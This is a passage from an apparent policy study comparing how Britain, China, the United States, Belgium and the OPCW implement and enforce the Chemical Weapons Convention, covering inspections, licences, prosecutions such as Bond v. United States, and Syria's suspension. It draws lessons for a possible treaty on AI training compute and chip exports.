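The government can also remove a suspected weapon without prosecuting anyone. If the Secretary of State has reasonable cause to believe that an object is a chemical weapon, officials may enter the premises with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant and take the object away. During the next six months, the Secretary of State must notify anyone with a material interest in it and allow time for objections. In the six months after that, he may order its destruction at the former holder's expense. Otherwise, he must return it. The procedure works because the owner no longer has the seized chemical, whereas an AI developer whose servers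 officials had seized might still have copies of the model elsewhere.

### Licences, information and entry

A hospital or laboratory needs a licence to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals, even for a harmless purpose, and the Secretary of State may grant one "on such terms as he thinks fit". Working without a licence is punishable by a fine, which is unlimited in the higher court, but not by prison. A person who lies to obtain a licence can be imprisoned for up to two years. Parliament thus set a much lighter penalty for scientists who neglect to get a licence than for people who intend harm, and an AI law could similarly distinguish an unregistered training run from a deliberately concealed one.

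Three powers to demand information support the system:

- The Secretary of State can make regulations requiring any class of people likely to hold relevant information to identify themselves.
- He can send any person a notice requiring figures needed for the Convention, or requiring that person to keep records.
- If he suspects an offence, he can demand information that would help establish whether someone committed it.

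Ignoring any of these demands without a reasonable excuse brings a fine, and knowingly giving a false answer can bring two years in prison. The first power would be especially useful for AI, because a regulator cannot send notices to the owners of large chip clusters until it knows who they are, and chips change hands more easily than chemical plants.

When the OPCW proposes a routine or challenge inspection, the Secretary of State issues an authorization that names the inspectors and describes the area they may enter. The inspectors need neither the owner's consent nor a judge's approval, whereas an American owner can refuse and make the government obtain a warrant. A police officer may use reasonable force to help the inspectors. The occupier may ask to see a copy of the authorization. Until the inspection is over, no court may question the authorization or hear a case that would delay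 the inspection, so an owner with a good legal objection can win only after the inspectors have left with their findings.

Anyone who obstructs the inspectors faces a fine but no prison term. Parliament gave inspectors easy access to check declarations. Officials who want to search for evidence of a crime, which could lead to a prison sentence, still need a magistrate's warrant based on reasonable grounds for suspicion.

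The Act protects companies' secrets less thoroughly than American law does. An official who wrongly discloses information about a business can go to prison for up to two years, but a company has no special right to sue the government over a leak by an international inspector. The ban on disclosure also lasts only as long as the business or activity continues. This would be a weakness in an AI law, because details of a model's design or security could still be dangerous after its developer goes bankrupt.

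### The British system in 2025

The Act requires the Secretary of State to lay a report on its operation before each House of Parliament every year. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (July 2026), the department's National Authority contacts about 350 organizations a year. In 2025 it issued licences for Schedule 1 chemicals to 11 organizations for pharmaceutical, medical or research work, and only two of them could produce the chemicals. One shipment of Schedule 1 chemicals entered the country that year.

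| Category | Organizations declaring, 1997 | Organizations declaring, 2025 | OPCW inspections, 2025 | OPCW inspections, 1997–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 48 |
| Schedule 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 132 | 66 | 3 | 93 |

A fifth inspection in 2025 covered the site where Britain stores and destroys old chemical weapons, at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. The Schedule 1 inspection also took place at Porton Down, so inspectors from The Hague visited only three commercial sites that year. They took samples for analysis at one of them.

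A further 253 organizations reported amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals too small to need a full declaration. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these reports, and the government adds the amounts together to give the OPCW national totals. Most organizations that report under the British Act are therefore small users and traders whose sites the OPCW does not routinely inspect.

The department met every OPCW deadline and reports that all inspected sites gave "first-class co-operation" and that no issues remained unresolved. It lists no prosecutions, fines, refused licences or revoked licences. There may have been none, since the regulated group is small and mostly well known to officials. But Parliament required only a report "on the operation of this Act" and did not specify its contents, so a minister can comply while leaving out enforcement figures. A legislature that wanted to know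 whether an AI law had any effect would do better to list the figures it expects, including refusals, formal notices, penalties and late declarations.

### China's permits and penalties

The basic Chinese text is the *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. It divides controlled chemicals into four categories. The first three largely correspond to the treaty's schedules, and the fourth covers other organic chemicals except explosives and pure hydrocarbons. The State Council revised the rules in 2011 but left the maximum fines at their 1995 levels.

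The working procedures are in *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), the detailed rules of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which replaced a 1997 version at the start of 2019. A company that wants to make a Schedule 2 chemical must pass through three stages:

1. Before building, it applies to the provincial industry department, which has 20 working days to review the plan. The ministry then has another 20 to decide.
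2. Within 40 working days of finishing the plant, the company applies for an acceptance check. The plant fails if its rated capacity is 150 per cent or more of the approved design.
3. The company then applies for a production permit. Provincial officials send experts to the site, and the ministry makes the final decision. The permit lasts five years.

The same procedure applies to Schedule 3 chemicals and to unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. For other unscheduled organic chemicals, a company only has to notify the province before starting production. Schedule 1 chemicals need the ministry's approval, and only small facilities it has designated may make them.

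The Chinese government exercises control earlier than the British government does, and over many more companies, because British law requires a licence only for Schedule 1 chemicals and otherwise relies on reports. A system like China's could work for AI data centres. Officials would approve the planned computing capacity before construction and then count the chips before the owner switched them on. They would have to repeat the count, because an owner can replace chips with faster ones without altering the building.

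Controls continue after production starts. A company needs a provincial permit to trade in or use Schedule 2 chemicals, and buyers and sellers must check each other's permits and keep copies. Only government-designated companies may import or export chemicals in the first three categories. A producer that expects to exceed its declared plans must report the change at least 20 working days in advance. A company that closes must hand its production records to the authorities. The same rule would be sensible for AI, where a start-up could complete a large training run and close soon afterwards.

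China's fines are low. If a company produces a controlled chemical without permission, the authorities first order it to correct the violation. If it misses the deadline, they may fine it up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), and in serious cases the provincial government can halt production. Hiding data carries a fine of up to 50,000 yuan. A company that refuses or obstructs an international inspection faces an order to comply, a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (a little over $4,000).

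A large company would hardly notice fines of this size, so the permit requirement probably does more to secure compliance. To obtain a permit, a company must have gone five years without illegally producing, trading or using controlled chemicals. An AI regulator that could withhold permission for a developer's next data centre would likewise have more influence over that developer than such fines would give it.

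In China, serious cases go to the criminal courts. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, an amendment to the Criminal Law in December 2001 made it a crime to illegally make, transport, store or use toxic substances in a way that endangers public safety. Under Article 125 of that law, penalties for illegal manufacture, trade, transport or storage start at three years in prison and rise to death in the gravest cases. The crime depends on toxicity and public danger, whereas the British offence depends on whether the chemical is a weapon as the treaty defines it. A Chinese court could reach the same result in most imaginable cases, but a prosecutor might find it harder to convict someone who had only designed a weapon or had acquired ingredients that were not yet dangerous. The regulations on controlled chemicals apply only within China, so conduct abroad falls under the general rules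 of the Criminal Law.

### From the joint meeting to the county office

A joint meeting of 17 government bodies heads the Chinese system, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The joint meeting coordinates policy, proposes changes to the law and arranges for OPCW inspections. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles daily business. The joint meeting held its seventh plenary session in May 2025 and called for closer coordination between departments and provinces, according to *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (GMT8 Press, 2025).

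China's provinces have their own implementing bodies, and so do cities and counties with large chemical industries. The 2018 rules require each level of government to pay for this work from its own budget. Local officials check the data that companies submit before passing it to higher levels of government, and they also inspect the companies.

Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, provides an example of these inspections. In *关于印发2025年度监控化学品“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案的通知* (2025), the Chongqing Economic and Information Technology Commission announced that it would draw two companies at random and visit them between June and September. These were 18 per cent of the companies it regulated, which implies a total of about eleven. At that rate a company could expect a local inspection every five or six years. The inspectors were to choose what to check from a list that included permits,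 storage, production records, the data reported to the government and the company's readiness for an OPCW visit.

Conditions are less orderly in Xinjiang. The region's Department of Industry and Information Technology passed the 2018 rules to its local offices with a notice, *关于转发《〈中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例〉实施细则》的通知*, that described the region's companies as numerous, often small, widely scattered and uneven in their technology. The department told the offices to find out which companies in their areas produced or used controlled chemicals, so it evidently still lacked a complete list more than twenty years after the first regulations.

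Local inspectors can visit far more plants than the OPCW can, and they know the companies. But they work for governments that want the jobs and tax revenue those companies bring, so they may be reluctant to report a large employer. Chinese local governments also compete for data centres, so an AI treaty that relied on local inspectors would need the central ministry or international inspectors to recheck some of their work.

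### The figures on declared sites and inspections

In 2023 China declared 1,450 plant sites for the previous year's activity, according to its foreign ministry. Of these, 1,390 were large enough for routine inspection, about 28 per cent of all such sites worldwide. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper by the State Council Information Office, reports 701 OPCW inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. Most of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there during the Second World War.

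All of these figures come from the Chinese government. The inspection totals are easier to trust because the OPCW carried out the inspections and would know if they were wrong. The number of sites depends on what companies told local officials and what those officials passed on. The government also states that every inspection confirmed China's compliance, but the inspection reports are confidential. The British claim of first-class cooperation also rests on its government's word.

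China has received more inspections than any other country, but a plant there is less likely to be inspected than a plant in Britain. From 2018 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW made 75 industry inspections in China and 19 in Britain. Britain had 84 declarations from producers and users of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals in 2022, and China had 1,450 sites. Britain therefore received about four times as many inspections per declaration as China did per site, though the comparison is rough because Britain counts organizations and China counts sites. At 15 inspections a year, the OPCW would need more than 90 years to visit each of the 1,390 Chinese sites once.

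The main reason is that the OPCW spreads its inspections across countries. For plants that make unscheduled chemicals, the treaty requires a fair geographical distribution, and under a 2011 Executive Council decision, no state party should go more than about eight years between industry inspections. China wants inspections to remain spread out. In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) warned of a "tipping point" within five to eight years, when the number of countries with uninspected plants of this kind would fall from 50 to 30 and inspections would become more concentrated. It proposed treating plants as uninspected again once enough time had passed since their first inspection, which would bring other countries back into the selection.

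China also asked for fewer repeat inspections of plants that handle one group of Schedule 2 chemicals, now common in flame retardants. These plants make up 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. There is a reasonable case for this, since the treaty ties the frequency of these inspections to risk. Fewer inspections would also reduce the burden on Chinese industry. China repeated its call for reform of industry inspections in a paper to the OPCW in November 2025.

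An AI treaty should not copy the geographical rule. Most of the computing power for advanced training is in the United States and China, so a rule that spread inspections evenly among countries would send inspectors to places with few large clusters. Negotiators could instead tie the number of inspections to computing capacity, but the two countries whose agreement matters most would then receive nearly all the inspections.

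The Chinese paper is more helpful on honest mistakes. Inspectors most often find errors in a plant's declared main activities, production capacity and product codes. Many companies cannot tell which organic chemicals they have to declare, so China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of them, checked it with the OPCW's staff and published it for free in 2019. For AI, a common catalogue of chips and their rated speeds would prevent many disputes over whether a cluster had crossed a threshold.

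### Who decides, who checks and who can object

| | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | The Secretary of State, for Schedule 1 chemicals | The industry ministry for most production; provinces for trade in and use of Schedule 2 chemicals |
| Who inspects companies | The OPCW, with British escorts | The OPCW, and provincial, city and county officials |
| What the government publishes | A yearly report to Parliament, with figures going back to 1997 | National totals in diplomatic papers and white papers; notices of individual penalties |
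| Maximum penalty for obstructing an OPCW inspection | Fine with no upper limit | Fine of 30,000 yuan |
| How a company can challenge a decision | Judicial review, but not during an inspection | Administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit |

China publishes more about its inspections than one might expect, but it chooses what to release and when. The white paper's chapter on chemical weapons gives no figures for permits, refusals, fines or prosecutions. The 2018 rules require authorities to publish individual penalties, so a researcher could collect local notices, but nobody outside the government could be sure they had found them all. The British report does not cover enforcement either, but a member of Parliament can ask the minister about it.

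Unlike the Chinese rules, the British Act expressly covers challenge inspections at any site, which could matter in a crisis. The Chinese rules oblige a plant to admit international inspectors if it exceeds the treaty's thresholds, and they define inspections as initial and routine visits "and so on". For a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, the Chinese government would probably have to rely on other powers. It has many, but an AI treaty should require each country to name in advance the powers it would use, because other governments would worry most about undeclared data centres.

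China's written licensing rules protect applicants more than Britain's do. They list the conditions for a permit, set deadlines and require written reasons for a refusal, while the British Act leaves the terms to the Secretary of State. British applicants once had a special right of appeal, but the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *The Chemical Weapons (Licence Appeal Provisions) (Revocation) (No. 2) Order 2013* (2013) abolished it for decisions made on or after 12 June 2013. The department expected this to have no effect on business. A company can still seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully but does not normally replace the minister's view of the merits with its own.

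A Chinese company can ask for administrative reconsideration, which for a ministry's decision means asking the same ministry to review it, and it can also sue. But Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a judge would probably hesitate to overrule a ministry on a matter involving national security. A British judge is freer to rule against the government, though on narrower grounds.

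These remedies mainly help companies that have been refused something. A foreign government would worry more about a permit that officials granted too easily, and it has no practical way to contest one in either country's courts. It would have to raise the matter through the OPCW or request an inspection.

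## Prosecutions under chemical weapons laws, and a government they could not reach

The clearest evidence of how chemical weapons offences work in court comes from the United States. Prosecutors there have used section 229, the main offence in the 1998 Act, against people with private grudges as well as those planning attacks on officials. The best-known case arose from an affair, and the victim suffered a minor burn to her thumb.

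### Bond v. United States

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States* (2014), Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered a second toxic chemical on Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007 she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Either chemical could kill in a large enough dose, but Bond wanted only to give Haynes a rash. Haynes could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

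Haynes repeatedly called the local police, who took no action and eventually told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors put cameras around her house and filmed Bond stealing an envelope and putting one of the chemicals in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with two counts of mail theft and two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. Pennsylvania prosecutors had charged her only with a minor offence over harassing calls and letters. Bond pleaded guilty to all four federal counts but kept the right to appeal on the weapons charges. The trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

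The prosecutors argued that the chemicals were chemical weapons under the Act's definition because they were toxic and assault is not a peaceful purpose. The federal appeals court accepted this, although it admitted that the same reasoning made every "kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" a possible weapons store. On 2 June 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse its decision, but they disagreed about why.

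In *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for himself and five other justices, began with the division of power between the federal government and the states. States normally punish local crimes, and courts assume that Congress wants to leave it that way unless it clearly says otherwise. Roberts found no such statement in the Act. He then found the Act ambiguous because its definition of "chemical weapon" was much broader than the term's ordinary meaning, and nobody would ordinarily use the term for what Bond did. On the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning a goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

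Under the majority's approach, a court must consider both the chemical and the circumstances of its use. The substances on Haynes's door might be chemical weapons if someone put them in a city's water supply. Roberts added that Pennsylvania's laws on assault, reckless endangerment and harassment were enough to deal with Bond. He doubted that the treaty's negotiators had conduct like hers in mind, but did not need to decide what the treaty covers. The treaty asks each country to act in accordance with its own constitutional processes, so Congress could leave minor poisonings to the states.

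Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with Roberts that the conviction could not stand, but he thought the Act plainly covered Bond's conduct, a view Justices Thomas and Alito joined. When a law defines a term, he argued, judges must use that definition even if it differs from everyday speech. In his view, the majority had found the Act ambiguous because it disliked the consequences of reading it as written. He also thought the new test would leave people unsure what was a crime. He asked whether stain remover that is not a chemical weapon in the laundry room becomes one when somebody pours it into a neighbourhood water fountain. The Act had been merely broad, he wrote, and was now "broad and unintelligible". The majority did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress power to punish conduct it could not otherwise reach. Scalia would have held that it cannot, but a federal appeals court later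 held that it can.

Scalia had the better argument about the text, because the definition is long and explicit and Bond's conduct fits every part of it. But the majority's worry also had a basis in fact, since prosecutors had used a law against chemical warfare to seek prison for a thumb burn.

### A treaty's definition in a criminal code

Congress took the definition almost word for word from the treaty. Its breadth does little harm there, because governments enforce the treaty against one another and none would ask for an inspection over poisoned goldfish. The government's lawyer conceded in court that nobody would expect an international incident over whether Bond was prosecuted. Breadth is also useful in a treaty, because a state that wants to cheat will look for gaps. In a brief opposing Bond's appeal, the Justice Department (2012) pointed out that a state would clearly break the treaty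 if it attacked an adversary with the two chemicals Bond used.

Once those words are in a criminal code, any federal prosecutor can apply them to anyone in the country, with a possible sentence of decades in prison. The Congressional Research Service (2013) reported that even one of the appeals judges who upheld Bond's conviction complained of the offence's "shockingly broad definitions". A definition that works in a treaty can therefore be too broad for a criminal code. If the legislature does not narrow it, judges may later do so in a way that neither the legislature nor the treaty's other members chose.

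Legislators could limit the most serious offence to conduct that might kill or badly injure a number of people, and create a lesser offence for everything else. If they want a national law to cover local crimes, they could say so in the text, which would have answered Roberts's main objection. They could also keep the broad definition but require a senior official to approve prosecutions, as Britain does by requiring the Attorney General's consent. An official at that level would probably have left Bond's case to the local police.

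The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a treaty forbids states to develop, or help anyone develop, AI systems capable of causing mass casualties. Governments could apply that rule to one another with some common sense, but if a country copied it into its criminal code, it might cover a student who modifies a freely available model, or a utility that sells electricity to a data centre. A numerical limit on training compute largely avoids this problem. But a law against helping someone exceed the limit would still need to cover only people who knew the limit was being exceeded, or engineers and suppliers could face prison for ordinary work.

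### What section 229 still covers

Prosecutors have rarely used section 229. In its 2012 brief, the Justice Department found only five other cases with an opinion in Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, in the fourteen years since Congress passed the Act. The government had dropped the chemical weapons charge in one of the five. Another involved possession of enough cyanide to kill 450 people, and a third involved an attempt to obtain nerve gas for an attack on a federal courthouse. The count leaves out any case that ended in a guilty plea without a written opinion, and there appears to be no official total for later years.

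The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) reports 68 cases of chemical terrorism or attempted terrorism in the United States from 1990 to 2020, including 36 in which the perpetrators used a chemical. The small number of prosecutions therefore does not mean that few people have tried to use chemicals as weapons. Some of the 68 cases happened before the Act existed. In others, prosecutors could have relied on older laws against murder or assault, which juries understand better and which do not require proof that a substance counts as a chemical weapon.

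After the *Bond* decision, other defendants argued that their crimes had been local too. One was Todd Fries, whose company had resurfaced a driveway for a couple near Tucson, Arizona. They disliked the work and stopped payment on a $200 cheque. In August 2009 he sealed their front door and garage shut with foam and left devices that gave off chlorine outside the garage and on the back porch. According to FindLaw's *United States v. Fries*, the cloud grew to about 1,000 feet long, injured several people, including emergency workers, and forced deputies to evacuate the neighbourhood. Fries later phoned the FBI, pretending to be a woman, and blamed an innocent person.

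Like Bond, Fries attacked a private home out of a petty motive. The appeals court still upheld his conviction and 151-month sentence, because the gas could have seriously harmed many people. Roberts had made the decision easier by listing the Fries case among the prosecutions his ruling would not disturb.

Martin Kimber, a pharmacist, was angry about his treatment and bills at Albany Medical Center in New York. He spread mercury around the hospital four times between March 2011 and March 2012, including near the emergency room and in cafeteria food. Kimber argued that his case resembled Bond's because nobody suffered mercury poisoning and anyone can buy mercury. Judge Gerard Lynch (2015) rejected each part of this argument in *United States v. Kimber*. Lynch found it enough that Kimber had put many people at risk in busy public places. The hospital was the only trauma centre within 150 miles,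 so closing its emergency room could affect a whole region. Lynch also considered the attacks terrorism in the ordinary sense, because Kimber meant to frighten the public away from the hospital.

Kimber received 14 years in prison. He also had to pay the hospital about $200,000 and forfeit the home and car where he had kept the mercury, according to the Justice Department's *Kimber Sentenced To 14 Years In Prison For Chemical Weapon Attack*.

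A crime with fewer potential victims can also qualify if the substance is deadly enough. The defendant in Justia's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015) kept ricin, a biological toxin, in his house and had thought about killing his stepfather with it. He was charged under the parallel law on biological weapons, and the court refused to treat his conduct as too local for that law. In 2018, Jason Siesser, a Missouri man, tried to buy enough of a highly toxic chemical online to kill about 300 people. His writings suggest that he wanted to kill one person over a breakup, according to the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced to 12 Years for Attempting to Purchase Chemical Weapon*. Investigators delivered a harmless substitute. Because Siesser pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether *Bond* protected him, but the amount he ordered would have made that argument difficult.

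James Morgan of Wisconsin never released anything either. The FBI searched his storage unit in December 2023 and found chemicals that could together produce a large amount of chlorine. He had discussed using the gas against about twenty government agents if they came for his guns. The Justice Department's *Wisconsin Man Sentenced for Possessing Chemical Weapon Precursors* reports that in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to 29 months for possessing the ingredients.

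Prosecutors can therefore still use section 229 even if nobody is injured, the chemical is on general sale, the motive is personal or the defendant has only gathered the ingredients. Courts in these cases rely mainly on the danger to the public, and an intention to spread fear strengthens the prosecution's case. Scalia's complaint still has some force for the cases in between. For example, neither *Bond* nor the later rulings make clear whether section 229 covers someone who tries to kill one neighbour with a moderately toxic chemical from a hardware store.

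None of these defendants was a company, and industry declarations and OPCW inspections played no evident part in catching them. Haynes complained to the police, the hospital had security cameras, and Fries left fingerprints. An illegal AI training run would leave no victim to call the police and no cloud over the neighbourhood, so people outside the company might never notice it. An AI law would therefore have to rely much more on registration, records and employees willing to report their employer.

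### The Belgian exporters

Companies did face trial in Belgium, but for breaking export rules. From September 2013, EU sanctions required a licence to export isopropanol at a concentration of 95 per cent or more to Syria. Isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant, is not on the CWC's schedules, but it can be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Syria gave up 133 tonnes of it for destruction after joining the treaty. The French foreign ministry later found evidence that the Syrian government had tried to buy dozens of tonnes more.

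Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) describes how the exports became public. Syrian Archive, a group that collects evidence about the Syrian war, searched UN Comtrade, a public database of government-reported trade figures, and noticed that Belgium was the only EU country still exporting this type of chemical to Syria after the sanctions began. Freedom of information requests showed that no one had asked the authorities in Brussels or Wallonia for a licence. When the researchers and the Belgian magazine *Knack* approached the customs service, it confirmed that it had already investigated and, a few weeks earlier, started a prosecution in Antwerp.

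The charges covered 24 shipments to Syria and Lebanon between May 2014 and December 2016. The shipments included 165 tonnes of isopropanol, of which 96 tonnes went to Syria, and more than 300 tonnes of other solvents. Customs had offered the chemical wholesaler, AAE Chemie Trading, a settlement over the first part of the investigation. The company did not accept it, and its name came up again later in the investigation.

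In February 2019 the court convicted three companies and two managers. The fines, as the law firm Duane Morris reported in *Belgium* (2019), were partly suspended:

| Company | Business | Fine | Part not suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE Chemie Trading | Chemical wholesaler | €346,443 | €50,000 |
| Anex Customs | Export paperwork | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Danmar Logistics | Transport and logistics | €75,000 | €50,000 |

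The companies therefore owed €200,000 together, a little more than a fifth of the total. Anex had gone bankrupt in 2017, so the state may have had trouble collecting the largest share. The manager of AAE Chemie received a four-month suspended sentence. A manager of the other two companies received a 12-month prison sentence, which is probably a stronger warning than the fines to people who arrange exports for a living.

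Prosecutors did not use the chemical weapons ban, which would have required them to show that the exporters intended the chemicals for weapons, or at least knew that the buyers did. Belgian customs had no sign of this. As far as it knew, the isopropanol went to the paint industry, and the same Syrian customers had been buying it for a decade. Under the sanctions, the important facts were the product, its concentration, its destination and the missing licence, and prosecutors could establish all of them from documents in Belgium. An AI treaty could likewise require licences for exports of advanced chips, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what a foreign buyer planned to train.

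The customs checks worked badly. According to the charges, officials did not discover that the licences were missing until after the chemicals had left the country. The companies said they had not known about the licence rule, that the government's online guide to export requirements was out of date, and that customs had checked all their shipments to Syria without stopping any. The companies had an interest in blaming customs, but the prosecution's timeline also shows that the checks did not stop the shipments.

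Part of the difficulty probably came from how governments classify goods. The trade code in the UN data covers both isopropanol and a related chemical, propanol, but the licence requirement depended on concentration, so an officer who looked only at the code could not have known whether a shipment needed a licence. Belgium also splits the work between its three regions, which issue export licences, and a federal service, which checks goods at the border. Advanced chips could present the same problem if one customs code covers both ordinary processors and the kind used to train large AI models. Customs officers would need each chip's exact model number and direct access to the licensing authority's records.

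Better checks in Belgium would not have cut off Syria's supply. Countries reported exporting about 1,280 tonnes of isopropanol and propanol to Syria from 2014, and more than half came from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon, where EU sanctions did not apply. The Belgian isopropanol shipments were less than a tenth of the total.

In a similar Dutch case, a Rotterdam court gave the manager of a wholesale business a suspended three-month sentence and 180 hours of community service for exporting 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria. The court acquitted the company because the prosecution had begun only after the business closed, according to Duane Morris. An AI law could close this gap by making whoever takes over a defunct developer's model liable as well.

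### Syria and the limits of domestic law

Belgian and Dutch courts could punish companies for selling chemicals to Syria without a licence, but they had no power over the Syrian government, which had used chemical weapons on its own people. Article VII left prosecutions in Syria to the Syrian authorities. Under President Bashar al-Assad, that would have meant Syrian prosecutors charging air force officers for following orders. A country such as Sweden, which claims jurisdiction over chemical weapons crimes committed anywhere, could try an officer who travelled there, but it could not put the Syrian government on trial or force it to give up its weapons.

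That left the matter to the OPCW and its member states. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. The declaration was false. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

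In 2018 the member states also directed the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In their fifth report, published in January 2026, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 (OPCW, *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international inquiries, but it is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. The OPCW cannot prosecute anyone, but it can pass evidence to a UN body that prepares cases on crimes in Syria for courts with jurisdiction.

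In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these. On 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members are represented, suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. The Conference said it would restore them once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures.

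The organisation had never before punished a member in this way, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the sanction largely symbolic, though it signalled that other members would not accept the attacks. The Assad government went without its vote for more than three years and still did not complete the three measures. The treaty also lets members take serious cases to the UN Security Council, but Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto there.

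Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities let OPCW teams visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and copy thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW now had information suggesting that more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, might have been involved in the weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the inspectors' visit in January, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

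The member states then had to decide whether to keep punishing a new government for its predecessor's conduct. Syria's obligations had not changed with its government, and as of 24 May 2026 it had not completed any of the three measures from 2020. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights in light of "any progress made", adding that this decision would not set a precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to Eyon's report for Syria's state news agency, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). At the same meeting, the Council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared material.

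This was a reasonable choice, because the new government was opening sites that Assad had hidden, and a continued suspension might have discouraged it. But the Council acted because the government was cooperating, not because it had completed the measures that the Conference originally demanded. Future violators will remember this, regardless of the decision's language on precedent.

An AI treaty would face the same limit if a government broke it. The training might happen in a military laboratory or in a company acting on official orders, and prosecutors who answer to that government would be unlikely to bring charges. Other countries could prosecute their own firms for supplying chips or services, but they would need penalties written into the treaty to punish the government itself.

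Those penalties should go beyond the loss of a vote. The CWC restricts trade in certain scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gives them a reason to join. Syria remained a member even while the OPCW was blaming its air force for chemical attacks, so these restrictions did not apply to it. An AI treaty could treat a serious violator as a non-member and require the other members to stop selling it advanced chips. This would hurt a country that imports its chips much more than one that makes them.

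## The OPCW's record of missing and partial national laws

Syria was also one of 27 states parties with no implementing law on record as of 31 July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). These states had either told the OPCW that they had yet to pass a law or had never reported one. The other 166 of the 193 states parties had reported some law. The laws of 130 states met the OPCW's full minimum standard, and those of the other 36 met part of it.

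In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) counted 131 states parties whose laws gave full coverage, 36 with partial coverage and 26 with none. The Marshall Islands, which passed its law in September 2025, probably accounts for the whole difference from the earlier count.

### From low reporting to a common standard

Article VII requires states parties to tell the OPCW what laws they have passed to implement the treaty. At the end of 2001, more than four years after the treaty took effect, only 59 (41 per cent) had done so. By February 2003 the number had risen to 82 (55 per cent). Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the situation unacceptable and counted the 68 states that had not reported as violators of the treaty. A government that had passed nothing could have answered that Article VII only requires it to report measures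 it has taken, but it would then have been admitting that it had not passed the laws the treaty requires, which is a more serious failure.

The laws themselves were often inadequate. OPCW lawyers found that only 42 states parties, or 28 per cent, had laws covering all the areas the lawyers considered essential. Of 86 governments that answered the organisation's questionnaires, 11 had no law enforcing any of the prohibitions in Article I. Only 57 enforced the rule that a buyer in a non-member state must certify how it will use Schedule 3 chemicals.

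The member states responded with an action plan in October 2003. About 60 per cent of them had reported by then, and about a third had laws covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The member states asked one another to send the OPCW the full text of their laws, including later changes. The Conference of the States Parties asked members to help each other with the work in five more decisions between 2004 and 2009.

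The last of these decisions, in December 2009, also invited the OPCW's staff to report every year on each country's progress. The reports go to the Executive Council and then to the Conference, so a government without a law now appears on a public list each autumn.

In 2013 the member states replaced the criteria for these reports, which they considered obsolete and ineffective. Under the new criteria, the OPCW checks whether each country has seven "initial measures":

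1. definitions of the treaty's terms;
2. controls on toxic and scheduled chemicals, with reports on imports and exports of scheduled ones;
3. the prohibitions themselves;
4. penalties for breaking the law;
5. application of the penal law to the country's nationals abroad;
6. a legal basis for issuing regulations;
7. a National Authority.

This is the minimum for a country that has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. A country that has either must also, for example, license Schedule 1 facilities, collect declarations from industry, give inspectors access and protect confidential information.

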